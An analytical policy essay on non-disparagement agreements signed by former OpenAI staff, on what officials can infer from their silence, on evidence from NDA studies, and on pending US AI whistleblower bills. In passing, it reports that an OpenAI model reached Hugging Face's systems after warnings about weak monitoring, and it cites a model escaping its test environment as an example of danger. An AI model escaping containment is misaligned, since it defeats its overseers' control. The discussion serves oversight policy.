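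One participant in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* thought that a non-disparagement obligation still in force should disqualify someone from most jobs in AI policy or safety testing. The concern is understandable, but a strict rule would let a company keep its best-informed former staff out of government by getting them to sign these agreements.

### The list of former OpenAI staff

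A LessWrong forum user called aysja published the first version of the post on 30 May 2024. Its estimate that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreement came from an incomplete list of former staff. At least 12 of these former staff were then working in AI policy and 6 in safety evaluations. This alarmed the writers, who doubted that people could evaluate or regulate AI well while legally bound not to criticise a leading lab. They named nine people in senior positions as examples, and some of them replied.

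| Person | Position in May 2024 | What the post later recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, UK AI Safety Institute | Had not signed |
| Chris Painter | Head of policy, METR | Had not signed |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Executive director, Horizon Institute for Public Service | Had not signed |
| Beth Barnes | Head of research, METR | Had signed, and OpenAI had recently released her |
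| Paul Christiano | Head of safety, US AI Safety Institute | No statement |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AI Safety Institute | No statement |
| Bilva Chandra | Senior AI policy adviser, NIST (the US standards agency) | No statement |
| Charlotte Stix | Head of governance, Apollo Research | No statement |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | No statement |

The writers had no direct evidence that any particular official had signed. They were asking people who were free to say so. Christiano, Leung and Chandra may never have signed, or OpenAI may have released them. Kelsey Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone on the list who had been bound, except people with mutual agreements.

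At least three of the nine had never been bound. The writers chose this small sample for seniority, but it suggests that the number of people who signed could be well below 500. Irving had left OpenAI before any of his equity vested, and Zwetsloot had left in 2018, before staff had equity to lose. Three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, were not subject to the agreement either, because they had refused it or OpenAI had never offered it to them. Seven people, including Kokotajlo, had publicly reported that they were not subject to the terms. Holden Karnofsky, a former board member, confirmed that he hadn't signed. It was unclear from the post whether Toner had.

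Before Irving gave a full answer, other users tried to infer from his behaviour whether he was free to criticise OpenAI. A former colleague thought he clearly felt free to, because he had disparaged the company on Twitter when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Another user replied that he might be saying only as much as he thought he could get away with. Irving settled the question by writing that he had never been under any non-disparagement agreement, and volunteered that he had a more ordinary, time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet.

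### Asking free people to say so

The writers wanted everyone in Irving's position to do the same. They borrowed the idea from the warrant canary, a notice in which a company states that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If such an order arrives, the company is not allowed to reveal it, but it can take the notice down, and customers who notice will infer that it has received one.

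A non-disparagement canary works a little differently, because nobody has to post a notice in advance. If Bob and Joe announce that they are free to criticise OpenAI, their colleague Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous, even though she has done nothing that could break a promise.

One reader doubted that the legal logic of warrant canaries would apply to private contracts. Warrant canaries rely on the American government having much less power to compel speech, especially false speech, than to prohibit it. A private contract can require speech, so a company that had read the post could draft an agreement obliging people to say they were free to speak. A court might well refuse to enforce that, and OpenAI seems unlikely to sue someone for refusing to lie.

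The more serious weakness is that people stay quiet for many reasons, as former staff did after OpenAI released them from non-disparagement agreements in 2024. If only a handful of the people who are free to speak do so, Alice's silence does not stand out. The idea works much better in a small group where everyone is asked, such as an advisory panel.

### Officials who rarely criticise companies anyway

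Jacob Hilton questioned whether the agreements mattered much for people in these positions. He argued that someone who leads work on AI policy or safety evaluation already has a good reason not to disparage a company in public, because doing so would make her look partisan. He said he would be surprised if such people had felt constrained in their official duties, though it would be quite concerning if they had. He also pointed out that several of the jobs required people to give up or donate their equity in the labs.

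Another user replied that an official may usually be wise to keep strong opinions about a company to herself, but that she sometimes has to give one. The user thought it a serious matter if she then has a personal incentive to hold back, particularly an undisclosed one. Hilton agreed and said that his first comment had come across too strongly. He added that an agreement does more damage the more prominent and credible the signer is, but he still thought it a mistake to see disparagement as part of these people's jobs.

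Hilton is persuasive about public statements, but an official makes many of her decisions about a lab in private. She may have to tell a minister that a company's test results are not credible or that its promises are unreliable. OpenAI's clause made no clear exception for a confidential memo. It is very unlikely that OpenAI would have sued over one, or that a court would have ruled in its favor. But an official who had signed the clause and took her promises seriously might still have chosen gentler words, and the minister would not have known to allow for that.

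Secrecy also damages trust in officials whom the agreement never influenced. One commenter argued that an adviser might truthfully swear that the agreement had not affected her work, but outsiders would be unwise to believe her. They can take a known financial interest into account, but not a promise she has agreed to conceal.

The discussion then turned to whether individual officials had done something wrong. One participant called it a breach of trust to take a policy job without disclosing such a contract. Another thought this accusation was unfair without evidence that the contract had changed someone's decisions, since many signers might have forgotten the clause or been prepared to ignore it. They may also have told their new employers in private.

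A third participant suggested that the evidence might be a person in a position of trust who said something bland about OpenAI, and who later turned out to have probably known something bad and left it out because of the non-disparagement agreement rather than ordinary confidentiality. Nobody in the discussion offered such a case. This is a fair test for accusing an individual, but almost no case could meet it, because the information she left out would usually be confidential as well, and both clauses would have forbidden her to share it. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence about whether the clause affected officials in general.

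### Beth Barnes's account

Barnes said that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty for criticising OpenAI had never affected her decisions. She had sold all her equity in 2023 to avoid a real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and it had not occurred to her that the company might take it back or stop her selling it.

She thought signing probably did have some effect, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps agreements, so that they would trust her with confidential information. An unenforceable clause can restrain someone with that concern quite well, because she isn't thinking about what a court would do.

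In her experience, three other forces did more to discourage safety-related criticism of labs. She ranked confidentiality agreements first, because they forbid any criticism based on what a person saw inside. She thought the non-disparagement clause matters only when someone criticises a lab using public information. That is slightly too strong, because the clause also stops a former employee from saying "I would not rely on their safety team", which reveals no confidential fact even if the employee formed that opinion at work.

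Labs also have informal power over what people say. A lab that dislikes what someone has said can become less willing to collaborate with her on research, or enforce its confidentiality policies more strictly against her. It can dismiss her colleagues or collaborators, make their lives harder, or lie to its staff about her conduct. Whistleblower laws do little about things like slower replies to emails, and a researcher may accept a risk to herself but not to a friend who still works at the lab.

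The last force was a wish to be researchers and neutral experts rather than an advocacy group. This wish is partly temperamental, and some of it is good for governments, which need advisers who don't campaign. But it also means officials should not assume that an expert who makes only measured remarks is only mildly worried.

Barnes's account is unusually candid, but her situation was not typical. She had pledged in 2021 to donate 80 percent of her OpenAI equity, so she had less money at stake than most colleagues. METR also depends on labs for access to their models, so their goodwill matters more to her than to someone who has left the industry. William Saunders signed to keep the right to sell his equity, and spoke out only after OpenAI had dropped its ban, so money and the clause evidently mattered more to some people than to her. Still, she is probably right that confidentiality agreements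 and informal pressure restrain more people than the clause, and both remained after OpenAI dropped the ban in 2024.

### What silence tells an official

A contract changes what officials can infer from a former employee's silence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 people who leave a lab have a serious concern about safety, and that only people with a concern ever contact the government. If 60 percent of those 30 do, officials hear from 18 people. Of the 82 who stay silent, 12 have a concern, or about 15 percent. An official can therefore reasonably lower her estimate of the chance that a particular silent person has a concern from 30 percent to about 15.

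If a contract cuts the share of concerned people who speak from 60 percent to 10 percent, officials hear from 3 people, and 27 of the 97 who stay silent have a concern. That is about 28 percent, close to the 30 percent for the whole group, so officials learn almost nothing from a person's silence. In general, if a share *s* of the concerned people speak, the chance that a silent person has a concern is 0.3(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.3*s*).

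| Share of concerned people who speak | Concerns heard per 100 leavers | Chance that a silent leaver has a concern |
|---|---|---|
| 60%: nobody has a restrictive contract | 18 | 15% |
| 35%: half of them have one | 10 or 11 | 22% |
| 10%: all of them have one | 3 | 28% |
| 0%: nobody dares to speak | 0 | 30% |

An official who does not know about the contracts will use 15 percent when the right figure is 28 percent. Canaries do not bring in more reports, but they show officials which people are free to speak. When half the leavers are bound, an official with that information can use 15 percent for those who are free and 28 percent for the rest, instead of 22 percent for everyone.

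The mistake is fairly small for one person but much larger for a team. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a lab has hidden a dangerous test result, that all ten people who have left the testing team would know about it, and that each would decide independently whether to speak. If each would speak with a probability of 60 percent and all ten are silent, the chance of a hidden result is about 1 in 22,000. If a contract has cut the probability of each person speaking to 10 percent, the chance of a hidden result is 13 percent. An official who reasons that somebody would surely have told her could be badly wrong. In reality, people on a team influence each other, so their silence is weaker evidence than if they had decided independently, and both estimates of the chance of a hidden result should be higher.

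The calculation also assumes that contented people never speak, which is too simple, because a non-disparagement clause does not forbid praise. If half of the 70 contented leavers gave officials a favourable account, 18 of the 53 people officials heard from would be critical without the contract (about a third), compared with 3 of 38 with it (8 percent). Officials would then have consulted dozens of former staff and still have a much more favourable picture than the staff as a whole would have given them.

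The results depend on the starting assumptions. If only 5 percent of departing staff had a serious concern, the contract would raise the chance that someone who stayed silent had one from about 2 percent to 4.5 percent, a difference that would rarely change what an official does. A contract may also deter people with moderate worries more than people who expect a catastrophe, since someone who thinks lives are at stake is more willing to break a promise. In that case, silence would remain better evidence against a grave danger than against ordinary carelessness.

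A lab's own publications can add to the confusion. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants chose whether to disclose information and others had to guess it. When a public signal was more favourable, the first group disclosed less and the guessers interpreted silence more favourably. The signal could leave the guessers less informed than having no signal. This loss was greatest when the signal was informative enough to change beliefs but too noisy to replace disclosure. A lab's published safety report might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not involve AI, and a former employee has far more to lose than its participants did.

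### Laws that narrowed NDAs

Nobody has measured how much these contracts reduce reports from AI lab staff. The best evidence comes from a study of other industries, summarised by the Upjohn Institute, that looked at Glassdoor reviews and three states' limits on NDAs.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier version of the study, used about 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to 2021. The same states were passing other measures against harassment at the time, so comparing reviews before and after the laws could not isolate the laws' effect. The researchers therefore also compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rare, since the other measures should have affected both. NDA coverage ranged from 41 percent of workers in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. The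 researchers then compared the gap between industries with the same gap in states that had not changed their laws.

After the laws took effect, the average rating in a typical industry fell by 0.16 stars on a five-star scale. The changes in ratings and in mentions of harassment were slightly smaller than in the published version. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more in the box for a company's disadvantages but no more in the box for its advantages, as one would expect if the contracts had been suppressing bad news in particular. Reviewers who gave low ratings became 23 percent less likely to hide their job titles. The researchers found no clear difference between current and former employees.

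Sockin and colleagues also looked at complaints to two federal agencies, which bear more directly on what governments hear. Sexual harassment charges to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26 percent, but the data did not identify the industry, so the researchers had to use a weaker comparison. Inspections after complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, rose by 43 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the pandemic gave workers new reasons to complain about safety.

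Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found a significant increase in whistleblower-initiated inspections by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, in states that restricted NDAs compared with states that did not. Worsening workplaces seem unlikely to explain the increase, because an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, found that safety and other working conditions improved after such laws.

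The increase in complaints to agencies is the most relevant finding for AI labs. Federal law already protected workers who complained to these agencies, and a private contract could not lawfully stop them. If narrowing NDAs still produced more complaints, the broad contracts had probably been deterring lawful reports. Publicity may account for some of the change. When Sockin and colleagues allowed for news coverage of NDAs, their estimate of the fall in ratings shrank by about a fifth. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the researchers could not fully isolate the effect of the contracts.

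Officials also learn about companies from the press. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that firms covered by such laws later received more news coverage, and that its tone was more negative. The increase was mainly in articles about legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and among firms with large workforces and high media visibility. The leading AI labs have high media visibility but employ far fewer people than a big retailer.

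Broad contracts probably also reduce the bad news that reaches governments from lab staff, though the size of the effect could be quite different. A Glassdoor reviewer is anonymous and may be one of thousands of employees, whereas a report from a small lab team is easy to trace, so contracts may deter lab staff more. But a researcher who fears a catastrophe has a stronger motive to speak than someone with a bad manager. Most workers can also recognise harassment as unlawful, while a lab researcher often can't tell whether a danger breaks any law.

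Laws that cover only unlawful conduct may therefore achieve less at labs. California's law took effect in 2019 and applied to OpenAI throughout the later period when its exit papers banned criticism for life. But the law dealt with unlawful acts at work and with contracts that people sign to get a job, keep it or earn a bonus, so it offered little to former staff who wanted to criticise a lawful safety decision.

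### Stock options and whistleblowing

Equity can discourage employees from reporting problems even if no contract mentions speech. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied companies whose shareholders had sued them over allegedly false accounts. Ordinary employees at many of these companies held stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price and gain value as the share price rises. False accounts usually inflate that price, so an employee who exposes them reduces the value of her own options.

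Posner (2016) reports on a study of 784 lawsuits against 663 firms from 1996 to 2011. During the alleged misreporting, the firms granted ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at other companies. The accused firms' grants had averaged 2.17 percent before the alleged misreporting began, and fell to 1.67 percent after it became public. Accused firms without a whistleblower granted 2.44 percent, while those with one granted 1.37 percent. Employees' total holdings were 6.14 percent of shares at the firms without a whistleblower and 3.47 percent at those with one.

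These figures fit the idea that companies buy silence with options, but they do not prove it. Firms that rely heavily on options may differ in other ways, such as being younger or growing faster. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, noted that whistleblowers had targeted only about 10 percent of the firms, so the comparison rests on a fairly small group. The data also leave out companies that were never caught, and silence may have worked best at those companies.

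The researchers called their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why employees did or did not report. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, an academic response, made the same criticism and found the evidence puzzling in several respects. But in a 2016 press release from Columbia Business School, Rajgopal said the research showed that even a small increase in stock-based incentives could make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing, which is a stronger causal claim than the study can support.

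Equity might also encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that an owner who plans to keep her shares for years wants someone to stop an abuse before it ruins the company. A former lab employee with locked-up equity might warn the government early for that reason. But this incentive applies only to warnings that protect the company's long-term value, and advice that leads to a costly regulation might not protect it.

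The study gives only modest support to the idea that equity keeps lab staff quiet. Options in a listed company during an accounting fraud are very different from vested units in a private AI lab, and a safety problem does not always affect a company's value. Labs also have an innocent reason to grant a lot of equity, since they are competing for scarce researchers. But the personal incentive to stay quiet could be stronger at a lab, where equity can be most of a family's wealth.

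OpenAI's old exit terms created a different and much larger incentive to stay silent. Suppose a former employee holds equity worth $2 million, and her report to a regulator lowers the company's value by 1 percent. She loses $20,000, and every other holder loses in proportion. If the company can cancel her equity because she spoke, she could lose the whole $2 million, and no other holder would share that loss. Removing the cancellation clause ends that threat, but while she holds the equity she still has a reason to hope that regulators leave the company alone.

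## Proposals to let governments hear more

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several laws to protect lab staff who warn officials of danger, but Congress had not passed a whistleblower law specific to AI. Governments can remove some of the barriers without a new law by changing how they hire advisers, receive reports and buy AI.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley and five other senators, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect someone who first speaks to an official a year after resigning. It would apply to almost any employer, including a hospital that uses diagnostic software.

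The bill protects reports on two subjects. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 is an example. He would not have needed to show that anyone had broken a law.

The other subject is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Read strictly, the second part requires the report to cover the company's poor response as well as the danger. An employee who told a regulator about a danger on the day she found it might have to argue that her employer had already responded badly. This will rarely matter, because most people go outside the company only after it has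 ignored them. A breach of a state law such as SB 53 would not be enough by itself.

She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. Reports to managers count too. But the list does not clearly include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, because it is not a regulator. Its staff may be the federal officials best able to understand her evidence, so Congress should name CAISI in the list.

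An employer could not punish her through the terms of her "employment or post-employment". That should cover a cancelled equity grant or exclusion from a share sale. She would file a complaint with the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees. Someone who resigned voluntarily has little use for reinstatement or back pay, but compensation could replace lost equity.

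The bill gives a former employee at least three years to sue, but she must first complain to the Labor Department under a procedure borrowed from aviation law, which normally allows only 90 days. If she waited a year, she might be too late to do either.

No contract could waive these rights, and no arbitration clause could keep a former employee from using them, so a lab would struggle to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who made a protected report. However, the bill would not punish a company for keeping such terms in its contracts, so a former employee who read only her contract would still think she had to stay silent.

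The bill may also fail to protect a researcher whose report discloses a trade secret. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the existing federal immunity for trade secrets covers reports of suspected violations of law, but not reports of dangers that break no law. If a researcher described a secret safeguard to show that it did not work, the company could argue that she had broken trade secret law and that her report was therefore not a lawful act. A judge might well reject this argument, because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could rule it out by extending the immunity to every report the bill is meant to protect.

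### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

Congress adopted this standard for federal civil servants in 1978. One of the best-known cases concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who told a newspaper in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. The Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court explained how to judge such a warning. A danger is more specific if the harm is likely and would come soon, and it does not qualify if it depends on speculative or improbable conditions. The severity of the harm determines whether the danger is substantial. In 2011 the board that hears civil servants' appeals ordered the department to reinstate her.

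Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. A shortage of police officers, for example, is far below SB 53's threshold.

But the standard fits some AI risks poorly. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 1 percent chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A faulty machine with a 50 percent chance of killing ten workers amounts to only five, yet a court would more readily call the machine a specific danger because the harm is likely. The researcher would have a stronger case if she reported something that had already happened, such as a failed test, and explained what it could lead to.

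The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would have faced this difficulty. Before one of the company's models reached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI could have called the danger speculative. The breach is good evidence that it was not, but the employees needed to know months before the breach whether the law protected them.

Companies can fairly object that a standard this vague makes it hard to know which reports they must tolerate. SB 53's numerical threshold is more precise but hard for an employee to apply. Congress could keep the general standard and add examples that always qualify, such as a model's escape from its test environment. That would give both sides more certainty without excluding dangers that legislators have not thought of.

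Some reports will also come from people with a grudge. S. 1792 requires a reasonable belief but not a pure motive, which seems right, because an angry employee may have an accurate document. Someone who invents a danger would not meet that requirement, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The company may still spend time answering a weak complaint, so officials should look for corroboration before opening a full investigation.

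### Where the federal proposals stand

The U.S. Senate sent S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicised a letter to the committee's chairman from 22 groups that support the bill. The groups wrote that insiders often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill and its House companion, H.R. 3460, as introduced, and neither appears to have moved since. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

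In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the idea's best chance of reaching a vote. But on 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

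Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and there is no sign that it had adopted SA 6115. Party leaders and the armed services committees often settle the final text in private, and they can add or drop provisions at that stage, so the amendment could still be included.

The draft Great American AI Act is much broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the bill unlikely to get out of committee, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. It was still a draft in August.

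The whistleblower section of *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) protects the same people, covers reports to the same recipients and offers the same remedies as S. 1792, in almost the same words. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and it has no category for weak security. It also protects disclosures "under" the civil service provisions that contain the danger standard. A court could read that as protecting warnings from lab staff, or it could hold that those provisions apply only to civil servants. Jay Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports of a violation of federal AI law, which would give a company some support for the narrower reading.

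The draft would make up for some of this by creating more federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to follow their published safety frameworks and report critical incidents to CAISI. An employee who revealed that her company had skipped a promised test would then be reporting a breach of federal law. Large developers would also have to give licensed private auditors access to their staff and unredacted records. But the list of protected recipients does not include those auditors, so an employee who volunteered a problem to one might not have the protection she would have if she told a regulator.

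The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. General whistleblower laws, such as New York's, would survive, but SB 53's whistleblower provisions, including its ban on contracts that stop certain staff from reporting, might not. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. That is true for employees in states with weak laws, but a safety researcher in California could lose protection unless Congress made the danger standard explicit.

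A narrower bill, S. 4631, has got further. The Senate passed it without objection on 21 May 2026, though the House would also have to pass it. The bill covers staff of federal contractors and grant recipients, and the text on congress.wiki (2026) protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It would strengthen these workers' existing protections and stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep workers' claims out of court. Several labs sell to the government, so their staff could benefit, but a former employee would qualify only if she had made her report before leaving.

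| | S. 1792 | Draft Great American AI Act | S. 4631 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Almost any | Almost any | Federal contractors and grant recipients |
| First report after leaving | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Danger where nobody broke a law | Protected if the company responded badly | Unclear | Protected |
| Security too weak to prevent theft of a model | Protected | Only if it breaches federal law | Only if it breaches a contract-related law or creates a danger |
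| Effect on state AI laws | None | Blocks some for three years | None |

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another AI safety bill in September. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bill. If so, a departing employee can influence legislators a great deal just by resigning and saying why, if her contract allows it.

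### What the bills would still miss

Sayidali and colleagues support these proposals but think they miss some of the pressures on AI staff. They argue that Congress could close the gaps with tools from other whistleblower laws. S. 1792 lacks the SEC programme's awards for whistleblowers and its fines for restrictive clauses. A ban on such clauses would probably help more former staff than awards would, because few AI safety rules yet carry penalties large enough to fund an award.

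None of the bills protects ordinary advice. Suppose a former researcher tells a Senate aide that a proposed definition would let her old employer avoid the rules. A non-disparagement clause could still cover her remark, because she is not reporting a violation, a danger or a security lapse.

The Speak Out Act of 2022 made confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in sexual harassment disputes if people had signed them before the dispute arose. Congress could pass a similar law making non-disparagement clauses unenforceable against anything a person tells a public official about AI, without affecting confidentiality agreements. Companies would have little legitimate reason to object, since their secrets would still be protected.

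### Asking advisers what they have signed

US conflict-of-interest forms already ask many government advisers about their equity and their financial arrangements with former employers. An adviser who holds a stake in a lab must normally sell it or stay out of decisions that affect it. The standard forms do not ask whether she has promised not to criticise the company.

Departments could ask former lab staff whether they have signed a non-disparagement or confidentiality agreement, what it covers, when it ends and whether breaking it could cost them money. The draft Great American AI Act would require outside fellows and consultants to certify, before doing AI work for an agency, that they would not perform tasks reserved for government officials. They could declare their obligations to former employers on the same form.

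If advisers declared their non-disparagement agreements, their conflicts of interest would no longer be hidden. A minister who knew that an adviser could not criticise a lab could ask someone else to assess it. But the agreement would still bind the adviser, and officials would learn no more about the company than before.

The form should include the answer "I cannot answer this fully" for people bound by secret agreements. This would warn an ethics officer without disclosing any terms. Some people might avoid government work rather than give that answer, especially if departments rejected everyone who gave it. Departments could reduce this risk by keeping the answers confidential and using them only to decide who works on which company. No government appears to have made such a declaration routine for former lab staff.

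### Getting a waiver from the former employer

A government that wants to hire a former lab researcher could first ask the lab to release her from some of her promises. The lab would agree in writing not to enforce any non-disparagement clause over what she says in her official work, and not to cancel her equity, buy it back or exclude her from share sales because of that work. A countersigned document would avoid the doubts that Beth Barnes raised about OpenAI's emails of May 2024.

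A waiver removes the legal threat from non-disparagement clauses, and also the financial threat if it covers equity. The informal pressure that Barnes described would remain. A waiver would also not help someone who wants to report confidentially, because asking for it would reveal her identity to the company.

This could give the company a veto over government appointments, because it could sign promptly for a friendly candidate and leave a critic waiting for months. It would be better to ask each lab in advance for a general waiver covering all former staff who work for or advise public bodies. The lab would not know whom it was helping, and the government could publish the names of labs that refused. Google's assurance to its UK staff suggests that companies will make such broad promises under pressure. No government is publicly known to ask for them routinely.

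Confidential facts are harder to handle because a lab might reasonably fear that a former employee would reveal a training method to officials who also deal with its competitors, or who later join one. The waiver could cover test results, safety incidents and security weaknesses but exclude training methods. It is already a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets improperly, but punishing the official does little for a company once a rival has the information.

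Waivers might also make people inside labs less willing to admit mistakes to a colleague who may later join a government institute. The exclusion for training methods would not help, because officials want to know about those mistakes. The problem would be smaller if the waiver covered only test results and incident records, not private conversations. Officials would lose some useful context, but they could ask the company for it.

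### A secure channel

Saunders asked senators for a clear point of contact. The EU's AI Office has gone furthest towards providing one, with its encrypted reporting channel. A channel gives a former employee a record that she made a report and to whom, which she may later need to prove that the law protected her. Anonymity can also protect her from retaliation if the company cannot guess who she is.

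An encrypted reporting channel does not change a former employee's contract, so sending a report that no law protects is still risky for her. The officials who run the channel also need to understand the reports they receive, so a technical institute might run it better than a general complaints office.

If a government collected lab secrets, foreign spies would try to steal them, and officials could leak them to a competitor. The best protection is to collect less, so officials could first ask for a description of the problem and request documents only if they needed them to check it. They could keep those documents on an isolated system, record who opens each one, and refuse access to anyone who buys AI for the government. The draft Great American AI Act would exempt auditors' reports from public records requests, and Congress could do the same for whistleblowers' evidence. If Saunders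 was right about OpenAI's access controls, secrets are not perfectly safe inside labs either.

An encouraging precedent is the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report aviation safety problems. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned, and it has no power to punish anyone. People who report problems can usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations. Identities would be harder to hide in a similar system for AI labs, because very few people may know about a particular failed test. The system would be most useful for recurring problems, such as rushed testing, that staff at several labs might report.

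### Making open reporting a condition of public contracts

A government can refuse to buy from a lab that restricts what its staff may tell officials. The United States has adopted a limited version of this. A procurement rule that took effect in 2017 bars agencies from contracting with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. Contractors must also tell employees that any such restrictions in older agreements no longer apply.

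That rule would help someone who knew that a lab had lied to the Pentagon about a test, but it might not help someone worried about a dangerous model that the government had not bought. A broader condition could require a lab to drop its ban on criticism for all communications with officials, and to let current and former staff report serious safety problems in any of its models. It could also require the lab to write to former staff about these changes, since many of them will not read procurement rules.

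Such a condition could change thousands of contracts at once, without a former employee having to identify herself. It would leave out labs that do not sell to the government, and it would not stop a company from quietly withdrawing its goodwill. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an agency that relies on a model may not want to cancel the contract or hear bad news about the model. The condition should therefore carry penalties smaller than cancellation, such as withheld payments, and people should be able to report to an office that did not choose the supplier.

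In the United States, a suitable bill may already exist. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements on the Defense Department's large AI contractors. Congress could add a condition on staff agreements to that bill. Classified projects would need a separate channel for people with security clearances, because a contract condition cannot authorise anyone to reveal state secrets.
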